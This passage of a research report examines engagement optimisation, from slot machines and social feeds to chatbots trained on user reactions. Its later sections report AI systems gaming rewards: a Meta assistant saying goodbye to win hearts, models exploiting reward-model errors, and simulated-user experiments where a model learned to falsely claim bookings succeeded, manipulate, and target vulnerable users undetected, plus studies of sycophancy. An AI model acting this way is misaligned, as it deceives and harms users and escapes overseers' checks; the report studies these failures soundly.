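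### Whether this is a case of misaligned AI

AI safety researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues goals other than those it ought to pursue. Some regard engagement optimisation as an existing example. A company wants to make something people value but cannot measure value directly, so it optimises engagement. Engagement and value then diverge in the ways described above, and stronger optimisation can widen the gap. The product ends up scoring very well on engagement while failing to provide the value that engagement was supposed to represent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that recommendation systems are perhaps the clearest demonstration of this.

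*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) explains why heavy use would tend to reflect users' impulses more than their considered judgments. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and vary less from person to person, so a system trained to predict behaviour learns them more easily. The system works as designed, but it mostly serves those impulses. *Position* (2026) extends the concern to language models, arguing that a model can be safe and broadly aligned yet still optimised for short-term engagement.

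The argument assumes that the company wanted to provide value and chose a poor measure of it. But a company that sells advertisements or in-app purchases may want the engagement itself. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it pursues goals consistent with the welfare of everyone it affects. In one example, a developer builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it has sharply increased political polarisation, and does not change course. The recommender is doing what the developer wants, so the failure is one of social alignment. Similarly, a chatbot that keeps people talking against their interests may be working as its owner intends, and the conflict is between the company and its users.

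Advertising can produce such a conflict even without measurement error. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of chatbot pricing in which a platform chooses how much advertising to put into each plan. Someone who asks an assistant to compare software products might get a worse recommendation because of sponsorship. The advice is then less useful even though the underlying language model is as capable as before.

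The disagreement is partly about whose goals should count. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) defines alignment by the values of the "principal" on whose behalf a system acts, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow the principal to be the user, the designer or the company. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours the developer at the user's expense, which would make Mark's satisfaction irrelevant. The definition matters less than the remedy. Better measurement would help a company that has misjudged what its users value, but one that knows what they value and carries on anyway needs a different business model or outside rules. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) warns that alignment work confined to the AI's behaviour does not address the developer's choices.

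Those who see misalignment can reply that some of these outcomes hurt the company too, so the system has failed its owner as well as its users. Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difficulty of direct alignment with a second version of their example, in which Mark is dismayed by what his recommender has done. A company would have similar reason for dismay if its users quit abruptly after months of rising session length, or if its chatbot's behaviour caused a scandal. Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which the company has no selfish motive, shows that the problem of measurement would remain even without the conflict of interest.

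But the threat of losing users is a weak safeguard. In the table above, a company that maximises session length stops at 70 minutes, where the user gains nothing. The threat keeps the company from going further, but gives it no reason to return to the 20 minutes that suit the user best. Competition may not help either. In an example from *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), a rival of Instagram switches to extremely addictive content, which lengthens sessions but repels users. Instagram may respond by showing fewer advertisements to compete for engagement, and could end up with more usage than before.

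Churn also depends on users noticing that something is wrong. Bob doesn't want to leave once he has become a conspiracy theorist, and neither does the user whose chatbot has made them 97% sure of an untested theory. Such cases can still damage the company's reputation, but only if relatives, journalists or regulators find out.

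## What slot machines, mobile games and social media feeds showed

According to the models in the previous section, a company can get people to use its product for longer while leaving them worse off. Slot machine makers, game studios and social networks spent years tuning their products for repeated use, and researchers have studied the people who used them. The researchers' findings are evidence about chatbots only by analogy, so they are strongest where chatbots share the same mechanism.

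### Slot machines and "time on device"

The gambling industry calls the time a player spends at a machine "time on device". Natasha Dow Schüll, an anthropologist who spent fifteen years studying machine gambling in Las Vegas, describes in *Addiction by Design* (2012) how casinos and manufacturers set out to maximise it. Addicted players told her they gambled to stay in the "machine zone", a trance in which worries, other people and even their own bodies faded from their minds. They wanted to keep playing more than they wanted to win. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an anonymous reader's summary of the book, adds that some players disliked winning because it broke the rhythm. Some jammed objects into the buttons so the machine would keep playing by itself.

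Slot machine designers removed whatever interrupted play, including the lever, according to an interview with Schüll on the podcast 99% Invisible. Buttons and video screens made each game three to four times faster, according to Astral Codex Ten. The company Bally aims for 3.5 seconds a game, or about 1,000 games an hour. Digital reels also let designers separate what players see from the odds they face. On a mechanical machine with three reels of 22 symbols, the jackpot comes up about once in 10,648 spins. A digital machine can display the same reels but pay the jackpot once in 20 million spins.

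Slot machines pay out on a variable-ratio schedule, meaning that a win comes after an unpredictable number of plays. If a lever delivers food on exactly every tenth press, an animal that gets nothing on the tenth press has a clear sign that the food has run out. If each press instead has a one in ten chance of delivering food, there is about a 12% chance that the next twenty presses will all fail, so a run of failures is only weak evidence that the food has run out, and the animal keeps pressing. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that animals on variable-ratio schedules respond quickly and are slow to give up.

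Skinner also proposed that near misses keep people playing. A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. In *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017) reviewed 51 studies of near misses and of disguised losses, in which a player bets 75 credits, for example, and gets 30 back while the machine plays winning sounds. Players who experienced many disguised losses tended to overestimate how much they were winning. Ten of the eleven studies that measured skin conductance found strong responses to near misses, a sign of arousal. Nine studies reported that near misses affected people's motivation or persistence, yet several found that players disliked them. A product can apparently make people want to continue without enjoying it, much as the formal model of impulsive use assumes.

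But the evidence that near misses make people keep playing is weaker than the evidence that they make people want to. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, trained pigeons and people on simulated machines and then stopped the wins. Near misses did not keep either group playing longer than other losses did. The researchers also found flaws in the most-cited experiments. In one, people who had seen near misses on 30% of spins made about 10 more plays after the wins stopped, against 6 or 7 for those who had seen them on 15% or 45%. The results varied so much within each group that a few very persistent players could have produced the difference. In another, unlike on ordinary slot machines, a near miss came before every win, so players had good reason to continue after seeing one. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* nonetheless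 treats the 30% result as established.

Regenerating a chatbot's reply can be compared to playing a slot machine, since the quality of the next version is hard to predict. The comparison works less well for near misses. Pisklak and colleagues contrast slot machines with basketball, where a player can use a near miss to adjust the next throw. A user whose chatbot has written a nearly correct program is more like the basketball player, because they can point out the error and often get a better result.

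Schüll's fieldwork applies better to chatbots than the near-miss experiments do. It shows that the slot machine industry measured how long people played, redesigned its machines to extend that time, and kept some customers playing after they had stopped enjoying it. But she studied heavy gamblers, so her work cannot show how common the machine zone is among all players. The comparison is also limited because a casino expects to profit from every spin, while a chatbot company pays to answer every message.

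### Streaks, energy timers and loot boxes

Free-to-play games cost nothing to start and earn money from advertisements and purchases. Many use a daily streak, which counts the consecutive days on which someone has played and returns to zero after a missed day. This gives a player with a 200-day streak a reason not to skip a day. An energy timer stops play after a certain amount and makes the player wait or pay to continue, so people leave with something unfinished and a time to come back. Both features can raise daily visits without making the game better, so the number of daily active users is a poor guide to whether players enjoy it.

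A loot box is a paid package with random contents, so it brings the slot machine's variable-ratio schedule into a game. *Secondary analysis of loot box data* (Close et al., 2021) combined surveys of 7,767 loot box buyers. The top 5% of spenders, who each paid more than $100 a month, supplied about half of the revenue. High spenders were more likely to have gambling problems, but spending had little relation to income. Studios call such customers "whales", and casinos depend on them too. Addicts and problem gamblers account for roughly half of casino gambling revenue in some places, according to Christopher Caldwell's *Financial Times* review of Schüll's book.

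*Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018) surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that the severity of their gambling problems accounted for about 5% of the variation in how much they spent on loot boxes, but only 0.4% of the variation in their other in-game spending. If the link reflected only a general weakness for buying things, the two figures would be similar, so the random contents probably matter. *Meta-analysis of the relationship between problem gambling, excessive gaming and loot box spending* (Garea and colleagues, 2021) pooled such studies and found a small to moderate correlation of 0.26 between problem gambling and loot box spending. People with well above average gambling symptoms tend to spend somewhat more than average on loot boxes, with many exceptions.

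These surveys do not show whether loot boxes lead people into gambling or people who already gamble are drawn to loot boxes. Brooks and Clark (2023), in *The gamblers of the future?*, followed young adults for six months and found that non-gamblers who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling by the end. That order of events fits the idea that loot boxes lead to gambling, though a taste for risk could produce both. Either way, studios earn a large share of their money from people with gambling problems.

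Concentrated spending is the part of this evidence most relevant to companion apps, since most of them sell premium add-ons. Selling extras lets a company earn 19 times as much from its most attached customers, which it could not do by charging every user the same fee. Chatbot usage allowances also resemble energy timers, because someone who reaches the limit has to wait or pay. The resemblance is partly superficial, though. An extra level in a finished game costs the studio almost nothing, so the wait exists to create demand, whereas a chatbot company has to pay for the computing power behind each reply. Cost would be a less convincing explanation if an allowance ran out just as a companion character was about to reveal a secret.

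### When feeds followed engagement

Facebook tried to replace one engagement measure with a healthier one. In January 2018 it announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive viewing. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that changes made in late 2017, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users.

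Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described what followed in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents. Facebook scored interactions by how "meaningful" they were, giving one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or simple reshare, and thirty for a substantial comment. But people write long comments out of anger as well as affection. Staff found that the new ranking favoured outrage and that political parties in Europe had shifted towards negative posts to keep their reach. The documents also showed that comments and reshares had been falling before the change, so Facebook had a commercial reason to want more of them.

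OpenAI's stated aim of "healthy engagement" faces the same difficulty, because whoever puts it into practice has to choose something to count. Facebook's experience shows that a good description of the goal gives little protection if the score used to pursue it counts comments, though it doesn't rule out better measures.

A study of Twitter compares engagement more directly with what people say they want. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023. They collected the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for each person and the posts that person would have seen in chronological order. The users rated both sets without knowing which was which. They judged that 62% of the political posts picked by the ranking expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological set,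 and that 46% expressed hostility to a political out-group, against 38%.

Users slightly preferred the ranking's choices overall, but they did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. The engagement signal was therefore a fair guide to much of what people liked but a bad one for political posts. When the researchers re-ranked posts by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but people might also have seen fewer posts they disagreed with. A chatbot trained on its users' stated approval could have the same weakness, since people may sincerely rate agreement highly.

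Facebook also learned that a short test can favour the wrong version of a product. In *Notifications: why less is more* (2022), Meta's data scientists describe a long-running experiment in which they sent one group of users far fewer notifications, keeping those most likely to interest each person. At first this group visited less than people who received the usual number. The loss shrank over the following months, and after about a year the group was using the app more than the others. A plausible explanation is that people who receive many trivial alerts learn to ignore them.

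A team that stopped the test after two weeks would have concluded that more notifications were better for the business. Meta's character team judged its chatbot updates by seven-day tests, which would be too short to detect such a reversal. The notification experiment is also good news for companies, since it suggests that some annoying features persist only because nobody waited long enough to see the harm. It is weaker evidence about features that users enjoy at first and regret later, because loyalty might never fall.

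### What happened when people cut down

Surveys comparing heavy and light users cannot show whether social media makes people unhappy or unhappy people use it more. To find out, economists have paid randomly chosen people to stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had one group deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These people gained about an hour a day, which they spent partly on television and partly with friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarised views. Their subjective wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

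The median participant in the experiment asked for about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. Under revealed preference, this would mean that Facebook was worth about $100 a month to them, yet people who gave it up were slightly happier and used it about 23% less after the experiment ended. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), a larger study by the same group of economists and others, covered some 35,000 people before the 2020 election. Those who left for six weeks reported a better emotional state than those who left for one week, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

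Part of the gap between how much people use a product and how much they gain from it comes from other people's use. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) found that American college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave together. Students were using TikTok partly because being the only one absent was worse. This mechanism mostly does not apply to chatbots, since a person who stops talking to a companion app is not left out of something their peers are doing. A study that paid people to give up a chatbot would therefore come closer to measuring how much the product itself benefits them.

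In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested for habit and self-control problems among about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. They paid some participants to reduce their use of social media, browsers and YouTube for about three weeks. This group cut their use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than others, which habit would explain. Other participants received a tool for setting daily limits on their own future use, which someone with perfect self-control would not need. They were not paid to obey the limits, but they cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks.

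The researchers combined the results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the experiment took place during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when people were at home. The two reductions are firmer evidence because they come directly from comparing randomly assigned groups. Either experimental design would also work with a chatbot, whereas applying the 31% estimate to chatbots would require assuming that chatting resembles scrolling.

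Sceptics argue that the average harm from social media is too small to matter or has yet to be shown. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) examined surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing and was about as strongly associated with it as regularly eating potatoes was. In *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health*, Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, which could have arisen by chance.

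That average is almost the same as the one in the 2018 Facebook experiment, so the two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than about its reliability and importance. An average also doesn't show how the harm is spread. If one user in twenty became worse off by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations, but a slight effect on everyone could produce the same result. Studies of chatbots that report only an average won't distinguish between these cases either.

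### The 2026 trials

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury delivered the first US verdict on an individual's claim that addictive social media design had harmed her. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old identified as K.G.M., started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, and compared the apps to a "digital casino", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70%.

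Jurors saw a company memo showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps. Zuckerberg responded to such documents with an argument from revealed preference, asking why people would keep using something that was giving them a bad time. One answer, from the experiments above, is that people keep using products out of habit or because their friends do.

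The verdict is weaker evidence about cause, because the jury had to decide only whether K.G.M.'s compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her difficulties and whether defective design led to her distress. The companies pointed to abuse at home and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported in June that the verdict had survived its first challenge. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies have since appealed.

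Most later cases ended before a jury could decide them. A Kentucky school district settled for $27 million shortly before a June trial (Reuters, *What's the latest in the trials*, 2026). In July a Florida teenager settled with TikTok, Snap and Google and dropped his claims against Meta. The next Los Angeles trial combined two teenagers' cases, and Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled two days before opening statements (Kitson, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*, 2026).

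The largest settlement came in August, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to end claims by 47 states. About $12 billion of that is a firm commitment to the states, paid over ten years, and Meta pays the other $5 billion only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap adopt similar protections and match their share, according to *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* (Maxwell, 2026). Texas settled separately for about $1 billion, so some reports give a total of $18 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, the $12 billion comes to about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year.

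The design changes may affect Meta more than the money will. Users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit by default, with no access between midnight and 6 am, and only their parents will be able to lift the restrictions. Meta will also stop sending them notifications during school hours and overnight, hide "like" counts and offer a feed that does not use algorithms designed to encourage endless scrolling. These terms target the features that K.G.M.'s lawyers had blamed.

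New Mexico won its own case against Meta, which concerned sexual exploitation and misleading statements about safety as well as mental health. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and a judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. The judge's other orders include a limit of 90 hours a month for minors, or about three hours a day, and restrictions on AI chatbots, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Meta has said it will appeal.

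Settlements admit no liability and set no precedent, according to the law professor Carolina Rossini, interviewed in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026). The Los Angeles trials were meant as test cases to help both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims were worth, and each settlement leaves one fewer test case. Gregory Dickinson, another law professor, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences on causation, because it is hard to show that a specific feature harmed a specific person. He thinks they are settling even cases they might win, to avoid the risk of a huge verdict. The settlements therefore probably reflect the companies' fear of juries, and they are poor evidence of what feeds do to teenagers.

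### How a chatbot differs from a feed

Schüll lists four features that hold people at a screen: solitude, bottomlessness, speed and teasing, which means giving people almost what they want (Michigan Public, *The surprising origin of 4 features that superglue kids*, 2026). A chatbot is at least as solitary as a slot machine and never runs out of replies, but it is slower, because people type far fewer than 1,000 messages an hour. Teasing is the least certain of the four, even for feeds. The psychiatrist Jonathan Morrow says that apps identify what people want and withhold it, but an app with imprecise predictions would also produce a long run of items that are almost right.

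The larger difference is that a chatbot writes its own content, while a feed selects from what other people have posted. Facebook could promote angry posts only after somebody had written them. A chatbot can praise a business plan that nobody else has seen, or continue a private story with the same character for months. Its developer also has more control. Although Meta cannot make a billion people write more calmly, a company that retrains its chatbot can change the manner of every reply at once, for better or worse.

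This difference matters in court. The plaintiffs in Los Angeles focused on scrolling and notifications because Section 230, part of a 1996 law, shields companies from liability for what their users post. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), a critical commentary, objects that this approach treats editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. The objection is weaker for a chatbot, because its replies come from the company's own system, but courts may still have to decide whether those replies are a product or speech.

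A chatbot also addresses one person in private. Milli and colleagues could compare posts that thousands of people might have seen, but anyone auditing a chatbot's effect on its users has to obtain their conversations or imitate them with test accounts. Privacy also removes a check for users, because a stranger may comment that a misleading post is false, while a chatbot user hears from nobody else unless they show someone the conversation.

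Users can also tell a chatbot how they want to spend their time, and it can respond. Someone who wants to spend less time on a feed can only stop scrolling or look for a setting, and the ranking system has to infer their preferences from clicks. A chatbot user can say that they want to be in bed by eleven. The chatbot can then remind them at eleven and decline to start a new topic, or it can prolong the conversation by asking another question about their day.

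## Training experiments with user approval and attention as the reward

A developer's choice of reward partly determines whether a chatbot prolongs a conversation or lets it end. Conversations grew longer when researchers at the companion app Chai rewarded replies that kept users talking. Researchers at Meta rewarded replies that users marked with a heart, and the assistant began saying goodbye too soon. Other researchers have run this kind of training on simulated users, so that a model could learn harmful behaviour without harming anyone.

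### Rewarding the next message

Chai published its experiments in March 2023. Irvine and colleagues started with GPT-J, an open model that is small by current standards, with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland. They then labeled replies as engaging or unengaging based on what users had done in 50 million logged conversation extracts, because paying people to label them would have been slow and expensive.

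The most direct label was whether the user kept talking. The version that worked best counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. Another label counted a reply as unengaging if the user pressed the button to regenerate it. The team also tried star ratings, but 84% of rated replies had the maximum of four stars, and reward models trained on the ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%.

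From these labels the team trained its reward model, R, which estimates the probability that a possible reply will earn the positive label. Chai's way of choosing among drafts is called best-of-N selection. If the chatbot drafts N replies, r₁ to r_N, the app shows

r* = argmax R(rᵢ), over i = 1, …, N

which means the draft with the highest estimated probability. If four drafts score 0.52, 0.61, 0.48 and 0.70, the user sees only the last one. Chai settled on four drafts. Using sixteen lengthened conversations by about 14% more but cost four times as much to generate. Slower replies also put people off, since adding an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

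With a reward model, the chatbot's conversations were up to 70% longer than without one. The team then ran a thirty-day test on new users with three reward models, each trained to predict something different.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
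| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one rewarded for continued talk lengthened conversations most and raised retention least, so a company that judged them by conversation length would have picked the worst one for retention. The version trained to avoid replies that people wanted to regenerate raised retention twice as much but barely lengthened conversations. The paper's summary presents the 70% and 30% figures as cause and effect, but in this test the version with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 17%.

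Irvine and colleagues did not measure users' wellbeing. A model as small as GPT-J writes many poor replies, so some of the gain in conversation length and retention may have come from discarding nonsense, which users would welcome. Some may also have come from flattery or from replies that left people waiting for more.

Nie and colleagues, on Meta's character team, used predictions of continued conversation more cautiously. They trained a model to predict whether the user would write again within ten minutes, and used it only to help choose training examples. Even so, their twelfth version failed because they had optimized too heavily for a reward model's score. A reward model trained on user conversations rated the new version's replies better than the old version's 71% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, rated them better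 only 44% of the time. In the A/B test, depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and breadth did not change. The new version also used far more emojis. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning that the model is exploiting errors in the reward model.

Over fifteen versions, the share of the characters' replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that sounded preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. Nie and colleagues count both changes as improvements. Users may well agree, but neither figure measures whether the characters became less likely to disagree with users when they should.

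### Rewarding a heart

Han and colleagues added predicted hearts to the training reward for the Meta AI assistant, and users gave 9.7% more hearts with the lower of two weights and 28% more with the higher one. Users put hearts on only about one reply in a thousand, so the larger increase means roughly 13 hearts per 10,000 replies instead of 10. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Scores from a separate reward model for helpfulness fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one.

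The training also unintentionally raised the share of replies containing "bye" from 0.7% to 2.8% in the version with the higher weight. People tend to give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have received one. In some conversations that version said goodbye at every turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

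This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. It also shows that rewarding approval and rewarding attention can have opposite effects on a chatbot. This assistant learned to try to leave conversations, so commercial rewards do not always make chatbots clingy. It learned this because of when people click the heart, which the developers discovered only by reading its training data and replies.

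Two other properties of the heart score matter more for users' welfare. It sometimes penalised justified refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal, and filtering the data hardly helped. It also distinguished poorly between true and false replies. A reward of this kind does little to make a model accurate, so developers have to train for accuracy in other ways.

### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

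The theory of changeable preferences predicts that a system trained on people's reactions will influence those people if doing so raises its score. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Micah Carroll, who also worked on the theory, tested this prediction on language models in four settings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

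| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | Good news, when the booking had failed out of sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant first experience after going ahead | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
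| Political questions | Agreement with the user's view | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The researchers had designed the ratings to reward harmful behaviour, so the experiment is not evidence of how often real people reward it. It does show that earlier safety training did not prevent a model from discovering harmful replies and adopting them once they scored well. Williams and colleagues call the setting with risky actions unrealistic.

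The researchers also tested what happens when most users give sensible ratings. In the therapy setting, they made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The background notes on these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the notes on everyone else suggested independence. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and went on giving ordinary advice to the other 98%. It still did this when the two groups' notes differed in some other way and did not mention gullibility. Nobody had told the model to look for vulnerable people, but it could score highest only by treating the two groups differently, and it could tell them apart from the notes.

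Such targeting is hard to detect. When 2% of users are gameable, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. A model trained with that share of gameable users also scored about the same as the original on published tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from safety datasets into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

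The other remedy used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced the harm, but the model being trained could still learn from borderline conversations that the filter missed. In the booking setting, it stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Customers might never suspect this advice, although they would eventually discover a false confirmation.

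When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, but this result suggests that a company could not rely on the model's stated reasons to find the problem.

Real users may be less predictable than simulated ones, and some would react badly to being manipulated. But the 2% result requires only a small minority of users who reward the wrong thing, and clues that identify them. A companion app that remembers months of conversation would have many such clues.

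### Where sycophancy comes from

These experiments show that models rewarded for agreeing with users learn to agree with them. Two studies by AI companies reach different conclusions about whether ordinary training data also rewards agreement. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of replies.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, examined the method in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all sycophantic. When a user questioned its answers, one early version of Claude wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. They then analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which paid workers chose the more helpful of two replies. They had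 GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply the workers chose. But truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

They next took 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison favored the sycophantic reply, because it was the best of 4,096 drafts and the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply. For the hardest misconceptions, though, the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

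Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to praise work that its user liked and to repeat its user's mistakes. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 drafts from an earlier model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured declined. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

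In a second, much newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim did not deserve it. They analysed HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two chatbots' replies, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. For each dataset, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. They conclude that the preference for validation is weak.

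These results conflict less than they seem to. In many comparisons the two replies were equally agreeable. In the rest, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Sharma and colleagues also estimated a mild preference, of at most 6 points, after allowing for other differences between the replies. The newer study mainly adds that much of this preference is reasonable. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, so people were often rewarding a chatbot for agreeing with someone who was right.

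For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points in favour of the more validating reply, while in Community Alignment it was 2.3 points in favour of the less validating one. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so of the three groups they are the most like users clicking on a reply. Training on feedback from a company's own users could therefore reward flattery more than training on ratings from paid, carefully instructed annotators.

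A mild preference can also have a large effect once training optimises for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that, to a first approximation, training increases agreement with a user's belief whenever the model's agreeing replies score higher on average than its other replies. The increase can be large because training usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose agreeing replies all score higher than the others by the same amount, g, and nothing else affects the score. The best balance is then

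odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(g/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. In the standard model of such comparisons, a reply that wins 59% of the time has an advantage of g = 0.36. If the chatbot agreed half the time before training, it will agree 67% of the time when β is 0.5 and 97% of the time when β is 0.1. Real reward models also reward truthfulness and clear explanation, which can cancel the effect, and this may be why Sharma and colleagues found mixed results. But the size of a preference in the data is a poor guide to the size of its effect on the chatbot.

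Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked at AI judges, which many developers now use in place of some human ratings. They asked a model to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some rubrics rewarded a chatbot for validating the user's views, although the request had not mentioned agreement. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 20 such rubrics, and on 20 others that prioritised the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test questions with the supportive rubrics and 36.9% with the opposing ones. The difference is modest, especially as the researchers had picked values likely to produce it, but it was still growing when training stopped, up from 1.7 points after 500 steps.

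The largest increase in inappropriate agreement came from giving models a profile of the user, without any training. The researchers gave 14 existing models a one-paragraph profile just before the question, much as an assistant with a memory might do. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. This matters for companion apps, which depend on remembering their users. The 7-point increase can't be compared in size with the gaps in the datasets, which describe people's choices between replies rather than a chatbot's behavior.

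The researchers all did this work at Meta, which has trained chatbots on users' reactions and has an interest in finding that human feedback contributes little to sycophancy. In the study's favour, they released their code, their automated grader matched human judgments on about 92% of examples, and the finding about profiles is awkward for any company that sells personalised chatbots. The study's main weakness is that they did not train a model on the human choices recorded in the three datasets, and did not study hearts or continued conversation, the signals that other teams at Meta have used.

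### Training for warmth

A company can also make a chatbot more likeable by training it directly to write in a warm style. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested how this affects accuracy. The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer tone without changing its content. They then trained five models, from one with 8 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

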